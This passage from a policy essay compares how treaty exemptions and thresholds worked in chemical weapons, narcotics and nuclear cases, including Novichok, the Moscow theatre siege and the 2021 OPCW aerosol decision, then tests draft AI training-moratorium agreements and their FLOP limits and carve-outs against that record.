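Concentrating most production at one facility lets inspectors know where to look. The treaty also restricts the equipment there. Each vessel can hold at most 100 litres, all but the smallest vessels together can hold at most 500 litres, and production lines cannot be set up for continuous operation. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, these rules are meant to make large-scale production difficult in practice. Without these limits on capacity, a state with a large plant could stay under a ceiling on output for years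 and then exceed it within weeks.

The 10 kg allowance for protective work lets a defence laboratory operate at a second site but keeps that site from becoming a second production plant. Hospitals and universities get a similar allowance, and the treaty does not limit how many can use it. A hundred such sites could each make 10 kg before the country reached its one-tonne limit.

A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year does not have to declare its production. According to the American commentary, routine inspection of such small amounts is not feasible, but another member can still demand a challenge inspection if it is suspicious. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Protective work, the permitted purpose closest to weapons work, does not qualify for this exemption, so a defence laboratory has to declare its production however little it makes.

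The inspectors' task also depends on the site. At the single small-scale facility, they mainly check that the declared quantities are correct and do not exceed a tonne. At the 10 kg sites, they must also decide whether the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", so the ceiling only partly replaces judgement about need.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already had to loosen one of its rules for small amounts. States must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member. This delayed harmless shipments, so since 1999 states have been able to send 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a toxin used in diagnostic tests, with notice on the same day.

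### Novichok and the limits of counting

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity.

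The OPCW said the amount used in Salisbury was probably best measured in milligrams. The threshold for declaring production is 100 g, or 100,000 milligrams. A few months before the attack, OPCW inspectors had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. Verifying the tonnage mattered for preventing chemical warfare, but it could not have shown whether someone had kept enough for an assassination.

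The Novichok agents were also missing from the schedules. This left a gap in monitoring, because a state that made one did not have to declare it under the Schedule 1 rules or count it towards the one-tonne limit. Making one to kill somebody was still illegal, because Article II covers any toxic chemical, listed or not.

Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised it. Russia denies involvement and says it never had a programme called Novichok. It suggested that other countries, including Britain, could have made the poison. In April 2018 it proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down. The OPCW identified the chemical but not who used it, and no international court has ruled on the case.

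In November 2019 the members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first expansion of the schedules since the treaty took effect. They adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. According to OPCW guidance (2020), the existing declaration rules and the one-tonne limit then applied to the new entries.

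Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW then confirmed that his samples contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the new entries. That chemical was not on the list, even though the members had listed whole families of related chemicals.

Russia denied poisoning Navalny, said its own doctors had found no such substance and accused Germany of withholding evidence. Forty-five members sent Russia formal questions under the treaty in 2021, and the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says Russia never gave them a substantive answer. At that year's conference, Britain said it was "not credible" that Russia could not investigate a poisoning on its own soil, according to *OPCW*, an account on the specialist website The Trench.

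Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and Russian officials attributed his death to natural causes. Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands later accused Russia of poisoning him there. *Russia’s Normalization of Chemical Weapons Use as a Future International Challenge*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that laboratories found epibatidine, a toxin from the skin of South American frogs, in samples smuggled out of Russia. Epibatidine is not in the schedules either, but if the five governments are right, the killing still broke the treaty, because murder is not a permitted purpose.

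A longer list would help inspectors but could never be complete. The *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's treaty authority (NACWC), sets out the criteria for listing, which include past use as a weapon and a structure close to that of a listed chemical. Members can therefore list a chemical before anyone uses it, if they know it exists, but they listed the Novichok agents after an attack.

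### The law-enforcement exemption and the Moscow theatre

Police in most countries use tear gas, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it. The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure. States may not use these agents as a method of warfare. They must tell the OPCW which ones they hold for riot control, but not how much.

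The permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" suggests that the exemption covers more than riot control. A government could therefore argue that its police may use stronger chemicals than tear gas. The American commentary accepts that states may use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but adds that the type of chemical must suit the purpose, so police could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners. The Red Cross takes the stricter position that police should use only riot control agents (quoted in Dando, 2020).

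In October 2002, Chechen militants with explosives took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to kill everyone. After three days, Russian special forces released an aerosol into the building and stormed it. Russia's health minister later said the chemical was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller used in surgery. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* says 125 people died from its effects. The US State Department put the number of dead hostages at 129, which may include people who died of other causes.

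Russia had a serious case for calling this law enforcement. It was freeing hostages on its own territory, most of them survived, and the militants could have blown up the building. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2011 that the decision to use the gas did not itself violate the right to life, but found that Russia had violated that right by planning the rescue and medical care badly. The court was applying human rights law, and no body ruled on whether Russia had broken the chemical weapons treaty.

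A quantity limit would have been little help in judging the operation. The same quantity sedated some hostages and killed others, depending on where they were sitting and how healthy they were. Doctors use such drugs safely because they watch each patient's breathing, which nobody can do for hundreds of people in a theatre.

### The 2021 decision

On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members closed this part of the exemption. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that their aerosolised use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It relies on a finding by the OPCW's scientific advisers that the safety margin can be very low because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently and police need it to work fast.

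The decision does not restrict the use of these drugs in medicine or for any other permitted purpose. It also does not mention police use in other forms, such as injection. It includes a request for the scientific advisers to keep the subject under review, since the decision's reasoning depends on the current state of the science.

According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), 85 members voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained.

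| Vote | Number | Members included |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 85 | United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria |
| Against | 10 | Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, Laos, Nicaragua, Tajikistan, Zimbabwe |
| Abstained | 33 | India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Vietnam |

Opponents objected to the draft on several grounds. Iran (2021) told the Executive Council that it had "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". A national paper circulated by the OPCW (2020) criticized the draft for listing no chemicals and for using terms the members had never defined, including "law enforcement purposes". Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2021), objected that the sponsors had titled the text an "understanding" and so claimed that it was not a decision. After the vote he told TASS, the Russian news agency, that about 10,000 such substances have uses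 in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and elsewhere.

The last objection is weak, because the decision bans a way of using these substances and does not restrict farming or medicine. A list would also have repeated the Novichok problem, since a chemist could have switched to an unlisted drug. The complaint about undefined terms is stronger, because the decision does not define "law enforcement", which could mean a police raid at home or an army's operations in occupied territory.

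The opponents could also question whether a majority can narrow the treaty for everyone. A formal amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. The OPCW's members instead used their power to decide any matter related to the treaty by two-thirds of those voting for or against. The 85 votes easily met that standard but came from fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice would not treat resolutions that Japan had opposed as proof of what all the parties had agreed. Russia could make the same argument about this decision. Even so, a government that used such an aerosol would now have to defend a reading that most voting members had rejected.

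Washington's motives went beyond hostage rescues. The *Condition 10(C) Report* says the effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, citing a State Department statement, reports that the United States suspected some countries of hiding weapons work behind the exemption. Using the exemption as cover is a more serious charge than stretching it, as in Moscow, and Iran and Russia both reject the accusation. The article also says the vote effectively ended the exemption, but this is an overstatement because police may still use tear gas.

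### How the narcotics treaty sets a yearly figure

The Single Convention limits the drugs it controls to medical and scientific purposes, using a method older than the treaty itself. In the 1920s, licensed factories in Europe made much more morphine and heroin than medicine could use, and traffickers bought a good deal of the surplus. In 1931, governments agreed to estimate their legitimate needs in advance and limit manufacture to the total.

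Under Article 19, each government now files a yearly estimate for each drug. It adds up what patients and scientists will consume, what factories will turn into other drugs, and what the country needs to bring its stocks to the planned level. Suppose a country expects its patients to use 100 kg of morphine and its factories to convert 300 kg into codeine. It wants to end the year with 50 kg in stock and has 30 kg now. Its estimate is

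100 + 300 + (50 − 30) = 420 kg

The country may make and import 420 kg that year, plus whatever it exports. Any excess left at the end of the year counts against the next year's allowance. If an epidemic or a new hospital raises demand, the government can file a supplementary estimate at any time, with an explanation.

The International Narcotics Control Board examines governments' estimates. Its 13 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. If a government files no estimate, the board sets one, even for a country outside the treaty. If the board disagrees with a government's estimate, it can publish its own. These powers exceed those of the whaling commission's Scientific Committee.

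Trade is the easiest part to enforce. An exporter needs a permit for each shipment, and its government may issue one only after seeing an import certificate from the buyer's government. Both governments report the trade to the board, which can compare the two sets of figures. When a country's imports exceed its estimate, the board can notify exporting states, which must then stop shipments to that country for the rest of the year unless it files a new estimate or urgently needs the drugs to treat the sick.

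### India's missing morphine

India is one of the few countries that legally grow opium for medicine, and much of the morphine used in other countries has come from Indian opium. In 1985 it passed a narcotics law with long mandatory sentences. Hospitals needed several licences from state authorities to obtain morphine, and many stopped trying. By 1997 India's yearly medical use of morphine had fallen by about 97 per cent, to 18 kg.

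Planners commonly assume that a patient dying of cancer in severe pain needs about 75 mg a day for 90 days, or 6.75 g in all. At that rate, 18 kg would treat about 2,700 people, in a country where cancer killed several hundred thousand a year.

India's own law and its doctors' fear of prosecution kept morphine from patients. The treaty did not impose this shortage, since India had the opium and could have filed a higher estimate. Parliament simplified the licences in 2014. But a low estimate can also hide a shortage, because officials often base next year's figure on last year's consumption, which understates need when hospitals cannot get morphine.

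The shortage is worldwide. A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported in 2017 that about 299 tonnes of opioid painkillers, measured as morphine, reached patients each year between 2010 and 2013. Low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of this. The commission estimated that India's supply met 4 per cent of its patients' need, while the United States had more than 30 times what it needed.

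### Diversion

The estimates system has done well at its original task of preventing the diversion of narcotic drugs from legal international trade. Such diversion was a main source for traffickers in the 1920s, but the board has reported year after year that it detects little or none. The board could miss some diversion, though a large missing shipment would be hard to hide because exporters and importers both file figures.

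Traffickers found other suppliers. Most illegal heroin comes from opium that no government licensed, and most illegal fentanyl comes from secret laboratories, so neither appears in any estimate. The system probably helped to push the trade out of licensed factories but did not end it.

It also works poorly when a government overestimates its people's medical needs. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had raised the national production quota for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were climbing. The pills counted as medical use because doctors were prescribing them, but many then reached people without prescriptions. The board could question such a figure, but it had little basis for overruling American doctors about what their patients needed.

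According to the treaty's preamble, narcotic drugs are "indispensable" for relieving pain. The board is supposed to ensure that enough is available as well as prevent excess, but it has more power to prevent excess. It can ask exporters to stop shipments to a country that imports too much, but when a country imports too little, the board can only publish a higher estimate and urge the government to buy more.

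## Tests of purpose, quantity and proportion compared

A test that separates permitted from banned activity can miss abuse or block legitimate use. The one-tonne chemical weapons ceiling misses a poisoner who needs only milligrams, while India's licensing rules kept morphine from patients. Treaty drafters have tried three kinds of test: purpose (what an activity is for), quantity (a fixed amount), and proportion (whether the activity's design and scale fit its stated aim).

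### The cases side by side

| Case | Exemption, and who decides | What is measured | Fixed number? | Who must prove what | How it came to light | Years taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Antarctic research whaling | State licence; the government, until a court reviewed it | Catch and design against stated aims | No | Japan had to explain its permits once sued | Open from the start | 26, from first permits to ruling | Programme cancelled, smaller hunt, exit in 2019 |
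| Soviet biological weapons | Definition of the ban; each state | Types and quantities against peaceful need | No | Accusers, without access | Defector, then visits | 17 to the defector, 20 to the admission, from signing | Russia withdrew the admission; military sites stay closed |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Civilian work under a UN disarmament order; UN inspectors | Growth medium bought, used and left | No | Iraq had to account for it | Missing growth medium | 4, from false declaration to admission | Demolition |
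| India's 1974 test | Supply contracts; India | Use of the plutonium | No | Suppliers, with no tribunal | India announced the test | 18, from contracts to test | No ruling; suppliers rewrote contracts |
| North Korea's plutonium | Treaty right; the state, under inspection | Declared plutonium against samples | Only as an accounting unit | The state must let inspectors verify | Inspectors' samples | Under 1, from first inspections | Freeze, withdrawal, 2006 test |
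| Iran's enrichment | Treaty right; the state, under inspection | Nuclear material | Only under the 2015 deal | The state must let inspectors verify | Exile group | About 18 of unreported work | Sanctions, a deal, bombing; still disputed |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Joint yearly grant; all members | Tonnes requested against alternatives | New figure each round | Applicants must show need | Public requests | None | American exemption fell 94% by 2013 |
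| Most dangerous chemical agents | Definition plus ceiling; each state, under inspection | Amount made and held | 1 tonne | States declare; accusers must prove secret use | Salisbury poisoning | Unknown | Novichok agents listed in 2019 |
| Sedating aerosols in policing | Definition; each state | Purpose of use | No | Nobody had a set burden | Open, in a Moscow theatre | 19, from rescue to decision | Members voted to exclude the use |
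| Medical narcotics | Yearly estimate; government, subject to a board | Amounts needed and traded | New figure each year | Governments explain their estimates | Trade returns | Usually within yearly reporting | Little diversion from legal trade; shortages remain |

These rows mix established violations with contested uses, such as India's test, and with grants that the members themselves approved.

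The long delays have different causes. Outsiders took 17 years to get a good account of the Soviet programme because they lacked facts. The whaling plans and the theatre rescue were public immediately, but decisions on them took decades. Australia spent nearly 25 years on diplomacy before suing, according to Mangel. Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner, but they could not have shortened the whaling dispute, which needed someone with the authority to settle it.

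### Purpose

A purpose test covers methods the drafters never imagined, such as murder with an unlisted nerve agent, but outsiders have to infer the purpose.

Inferring the purpose of research can easily become circular. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes a 1970 study that looked for features that distinguish offensive from defensive research. The study concluded that observers could perhaps tell the two apart, but mostly from what they already believed about the country's whole programme. An observer who suspects a country will therefore read its research as offensive, then cite the research to justify the suspicion. In 1984 the lawyer Richard Falk objected that a distinction based only on intent invites abuse and conceals it. Tom Dashiell, a Pentagon official working on biodefence, replied that a better definition would be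 "extremely difficult - if not impossible - to develop".

Both men had a point. Investigators can look for indirect signs of intent, and in 1993 American military intelligence listed about 40, covering staffing, building design, safety and other features of a site. Such a list can guide an inspection, but the safety features of Iraq's Al Hakam plant suggested both peaceful and military intent.

Accusations based on intent are also hard to withdraw. In 2004 John Bolton, a senior American official, conceded that some intelligence on Cuba's alleged biological weapons effort came from sources of "questionable access, reliability, and motivation", but he still called Cuba a threat.

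Several governments have avoided the problem by judging the act instead of the motive. Examples are the nuclear suppliers' ban on any explosive use of their exports, the 2021 decision on aerosolised sedatives, and the rule against landing protected whales for mainly commercial use. These rules are narrower than a general test of purpose, so a new method can fall outside them.

### Quantity

A state can breach a fixed limit, such as the 2015 cap on Iran's uranium stock, even if its motives are good. A fixed limit also lets an honest state know in advance how much is allowed, whereas a "reasonable" amount is open to dispute.

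Quantity limits work best when harm grows with the amount, as it does with ozone-depleting gases, and when a violator needs a lot. Any limit above zero does little to stop an assassin using nerve agent or a country testing its first nuclear device.

Numbers also tend to stay in use longer than the reasoning behind them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's figures for a significant quantity, roughly the material for one bomb, come from estimates that an advisory group submitted in 1977. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency later put the figures in its official glossary and still uses them for planning. A number can stay in use because replacing it would reopen an argument that members don't want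 to repeat.

A limit can also make large amounts look acceptable, unless states must justify what they hold below it, as the chemical treaty requires.

### Proportion

A proportionality test can catch an inflated programme without proof of bad faith. It requires a stated aim, enough disclosure to compare the aim with the activity, and somebody with the authority to decide. All three were present in the whaling case at the International Court of Justice. The court had no published aim to compare with Soviet activity, and no state brought it a case about India's nuclear explosion.

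Judging whether a quantity fits its stated purpose does not always require a court. Iraq bought almost 200 years' supply of hospital growth medium in one year, so inspectors needed only a rough idea of what hospitals use to reject its explanation. Japan's minke target was about double the previous one, and a researcher might have had good reasons for doubling a sample. Disputes over a factor of two therefore need experts, records and a judge.

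The test can also give advisory bodies more influence. Mangel argues that after the whaling judgment, a state has to explain how it dealt with a treaty body's recommendations, even if they are not binding. This duty is modest, but it produces a written record for the next dispute. Soon after the judgment, Japan answered the expert panel's objections in detail and resumed whaling anyway, which showed the duty's limits.

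Broad aims and good paperwork can help a government pass this test, but it can appear to comply with a fixed limit only by holding less or hiding the excess. The tests therefore work better together. Exceeding the limit triggers questions, a proportionality test covers activity below the limit, and a general rule on purpose covers methods that nobody listed.

### Missed abuse and false alarms

Whatever they measure, inspectors have to choose how much suspicion justifies an accusation. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), a conference preprint, uses limits on underground nuclear tests as the example. Seismic estimates of an explosion's size contain errors, so a government that challenges every reading slightly above the limit will accuse some states that complied, while one that waits for a much higher reading will miss some violations.

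The proportion of false accusations also depends on how common abuse is. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories use an exemption and that 2 per cent of them abuse it. Inspectors catch 90 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the honest laboratories. They will catch 180 of the 200 abusers, but they will also flag 490 of the 9,800 honest laboratories. Of their 670 alarms, 73 per cent are false. In general,

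share of alarms that are false = f(1 − a) ÷ [f(1 − a) + da]

where a is the share of users who abuse the exemption, d is the chance of catching an abuser, and f is the chance of flagging an honest user. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Assumptions | Abusers caught | Abusers missed | Honest laboratories flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
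| 2% abuse, one check | 180 | 20 | 490 | 73% |
| Same, but inspectors demand stronger evidence (d = 60%, f = 1%) | 120 | 80 | 98 | 45% |
| Same as the first row, but an alarm needs two independent checks to agree | 162 | 38 | 25 | 13% |
| 20% abuse, one check | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 18% |

Demanding stronger evidence spares most honest laboratories but lets four times as many abusers escape. Adding a second check spares more honest laboratories and catches more abusers, as long as its errors have different causes from those of the first. The inspectors who traced Iraq's growth medium had several such checks. The analysts who misidentified the Iraqi trailers in 2003 lacked an independent check because their informant's story had influenced how they interpreted the physical evidence.

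The rate of false alarms that is acceptable under a treaty depends on what happens after an alarm. A rate of 73 per cent may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a request for records, but it would be indefensible if each led to sanctions or an air strike.

Mangel urges scientists who find no effect to report how likely their test was to detect one. Inspectors who find no evidence of a violation should do the same, as the clean samples from Al Hakam showed.

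### Why some exemptions held

Each common explanation for why some exemptions held has at least one case against it.

**Independent permission.** Methyl bromide users needed other governments' consent for their exemptions, which shrank, while research whalers needed only their own government's consent. But outside permission did not prevent generous methyl bromide exemptions in the first years. Nor is it essential for preventing abuse, since most countries with civil nuclear programmes never built weapons, even though they do not need other treaty members' consent for each reactor.

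**Expiry.** Critical-use exemptions lapsed unless members renewed them, and they shrank. Japan's whaling permits also expired each season, but Japan renewed them itself, so expiry alone changed little. American production quotas for oxycodone came up for review every year and still rose steeply.

Openness seems to help mainly when somebody can act on the information. Judges in the whaling case could assess Japan's plans because they were published, and public requests for exemptions put pressure on methyl bromide users. Yet Japan whaled openly for decades, and Iran accumulated most of its highly enriched uranium while inspectors watched. The American methyl bromide exemption began to shrink while the size of the stockpile was still secret.

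**Physical difference.** A rule should be easier to police if banned activity looks different from permitted activity. Vaynman and Volpe tested a version of this idea in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) on 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period. They assessed how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how many unrelated secrets an inspection would expose. They expected arms control to be hardest where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

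Long-range rockets support the argument that weapons are easier to limit when they can be told apart from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. The two governments then agreed to missile limits that did not require on-site inspections.

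However, states can agree to inspections even without a physical difference between peaceful and military facilities. They accepted inspections of enrichment plants, which can serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this acceptance to nuclear technology's narrow range of uses, which leaves inspectors few other secrets to discover.

Their treatment of biology and chemistry is less convincing. They rate the two technologies the same since 1953: uses that are hard to tell apart, narrow military roles and wide civilian use. Yet the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections, while the biological one has none. They acknowledge that the biological case gives their theory only moderate support. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the failure of the biological talks partly to disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls.

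Physical differences cannot explain the methyl bromide record either, because the gas used in exempt strawberry fields was the same gas that was prohibited in others.

**Interest in complying.** Most growers wanted healthy crops and would accept a good substitute. Japan stopped lethal research whaling once it could hunt commercially. Interests may also affect how strong a treaty's verification is. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, counting features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The 1991 START missile treaty scored 58.69, against 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The paper suggests that political conditions better explain these exceptions, especially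 whether both sides had equal reason and ability to demand checks.

The scores measure how verification was designed, not whether anyone complied. They come from a two-day event, and the team chose the weights. Even so, they show that strong inspections alone cannot preserve an agreement. The 2015 Iran deal had one of the highest scores, 48.82, but fell apart after the United States left it.

Self-interest explains the most cases, but it is also the easiest explanation to invent once the outcome is known. The claim that a state complied because compliance suited it is useful only if there is evidence of that interest from before the outcome, such as the price of a substitute. Even a strong interest may not be enough. Iraq badly wanted relief from sanctions and still hid its programme for four years.

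Methyl bromide offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same treaty covered the same chemical under two exemptions. Critical uses faced strict yearly review and fell to nothing, while quarantine uses had almost no controls and continued on a large scale. The comparison is imperfect because exporters had less choice of treatment than growers did. But it suggests that an exemption is easier to limit when outsiders must approve each renewal, the ban applies if they do not, and users have a realistic alternative. Expiry or outside review seems much weaker without the other conditions.

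The evidence cannot support much more than that. Five explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only ten rows. The rows are also not independent, because North Korea and Iran belong to the same treaty history and suppliers changed their contracts because of India. A wider search would not add many comparable treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields.

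Choosing notorious cases makes this worse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, selected four historical cases in which "the violations are not in dispute". That is sensible for studying how governments respond to cheating, but it cannot show which rules prevent cheating, because the sample includes no compliant states for comparison.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared states with and without nuclear energy programmes and found that those with programmes were no more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Someone who studied only North Korea and Iran would probably have guessed the opposite. A similar comparison for biological laboratories would need a reliable count of hidden weapons programmes, which nobody has.

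### Would a determined violator need an exemption?

A sceptic can object that the wording of exemptions matters little, because governments that want a banned weapon will build it anyway. The biological cases support this objection. Smithson traces Iraq's renewed interest in germ weapons to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor and to Iraq's success with chemical weapons against Iran. The Soviet Union also had motives for expanding its programme that were unrelated to the treaty's wording.

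Exemptions can still change how hard it is to cheat and how long cheating goes unnoticed. Iraq bought growth medium under a health ministry cover story, and the purchase would have been much harder to explain if civilian biology had not been legal. But the exemption also made the programme easier to expose once inspectors had access, because they could compare the purchase with a figure for hospital use.

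Inspectors' access mattered more than the size of a programme in how soon a state admitted it. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on Iraq's programme, a tiny fraction of the Soviet workforce, yet Iraq admitted its programme much sooner after inspectors arrived than the Soviet Union did after signing the convention.

Miller argues that civil nuclear programmes have a similar double effect, giving a state technical skills but also attracting monitoring that can detect weapons work and giving the state more to lose from sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Miller, adds that a civil programme lets a state hedge without building a weapon. Neighbours may find that less reassuring than Miller does, since the hedge is itself latent weapons capacity.

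Monitoring a permitted programme does not guarantee early discovery, as the undeclared nuclear work in Iran and Iraq showed.

The objection also treats all potential violators alike. Weissenberger separates states that would comply without inspections, states that would cheat whatever the risk, and states that would prefer to cheat but will comply if detection is likely enough. Rules about exemptions can influence this last group most.

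His model can show how an exemption affects them. Suppose such a state values undetected cheating at 10, complying in peace at 6, cheating and being challenged at 2, and complying but being wrongly accused at 0. These values are again invented. With d and f as before, it will comply if

6(1 − f) > 2d + 10(1 − d)

If inspectors wrongly accuse 5 per cent of compliant states, they deter this state only if they catch more than about 54 per cent of cheating states. If they wrongly accuse 30 per cent, they have to catch about 73 per cent. False alarms harm honest states and also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects to be accused anyway gains less by complying.

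Suppose an exemption gives compliant states reactors or medicines and raises the value of complying in peace from 6 to 8. With 5 per cent false accusations, inspectors then need to catch only 30 per cent of cheats. But the exemption may also make cheating harder to detect. If the chance of detection falls from 60 per cent to 40, the state still complies, but if it falls to 20 per cent, the state cheats, although it would have complied under a flat ban with the original inspections. For a state that values a challenged violation more than peaceful compliance, no detection rate is high enough, and inspectors can at most provide earlier warning.

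## Exemptions in draft AI moratorium agreements, tested against the cases

No treaty limits the size of the AI models that anyone may train. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Several researchers have drafted agreements that would halt training of the most capable models, though most of these drafts would let some of that training continue. No government has adopted any of them, so only their wording can be compared with the record of earlier treaties.

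### What the most detailed draft permits

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft agreement in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute is a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The team proposes a coalition led by the United States and China but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

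The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and sets different rules for different amounts:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leading ones in 2025, took about three times that much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
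- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission. Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, could do that much in about a week. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

People could keep using existing models. They could also train an existing model further, which the draft calls post-training, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

The coalition's technical body could authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its director-general. A carve-out could permit a supervised training run above the ban threshold, or make approval the default for certain runs in the monitored range. Either the United States or China could veto any carve-out. The draft sets no limit on the size of an exempt run and no expiry date for carve-outs.

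A separate article restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train on scattered computers, and advances in making or designing AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored by governments) or prohibited. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted unless it advances general abilities.

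The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore not have to prove the developer's intent, which was the hardest thing to prove in the biological weapons cases.

### The paper and the book

A similar treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. The training limits are the same as in the paper, but the rules for exemptions differ. For example, the two-thirds vote on carve-outs appears only in the book's training article, Article IV. The research limits in Article VIII are also broader than the paper's.

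| Rule | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Approving runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both sign | A new agency decides, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
| Approved list of training methods | Yes | No |
| Granting carve-outs | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council |
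| Restricted research | Work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and research on other approaches to AI |
| Inspecting a suspected site | The United States and China must agree | A majority of the council |

The book's 30-day rule protects developers from a slow agency, but an overworked agency could approve runs by accident by missing the deadline. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, as often as it likes. Under the methyl bromide rules, a use stayed banned unless an exemption was approved.

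The book's two-thirds vote would make carve-outs harder to obtain than most other decisions. Six of the 15 council members could block a carve-out, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The text needs to be corrected, though, because its article on voting conflicts with the two-thirds rule by requiring only a simple majority for all decisions except choosing or removing a director-general.

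### Drafts with different exemptions

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but includes no exemption for medicine or safety work. It bans possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw models that companies have already trained. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above that level, according to Scher and colleagues.

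Miotti's treaty would exempt an institution rather than a purpose. It would commit governments to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would itself research very powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely, and it would judge that evidence itself.

Other proposals go further and reserve some dangerous training for one international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and her co-authors decline to exempt an international research institute from their own treaty. They give no reason, but a good one is that a dangerous model would be no safer in the hands of an international body, and keeping it at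 a known location would make it a target for theft.

One draft treaty would make a pause conditional instead of setting a fixed ban. Developers working above a computation threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would decide whether the risk was acceptable, and states would have to pause development if it was not.

The best-known proposals of 2026 are less specific. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. As reported, neither would limit training, so neither needs an exemption.

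### What a fixed cap is worth after three years

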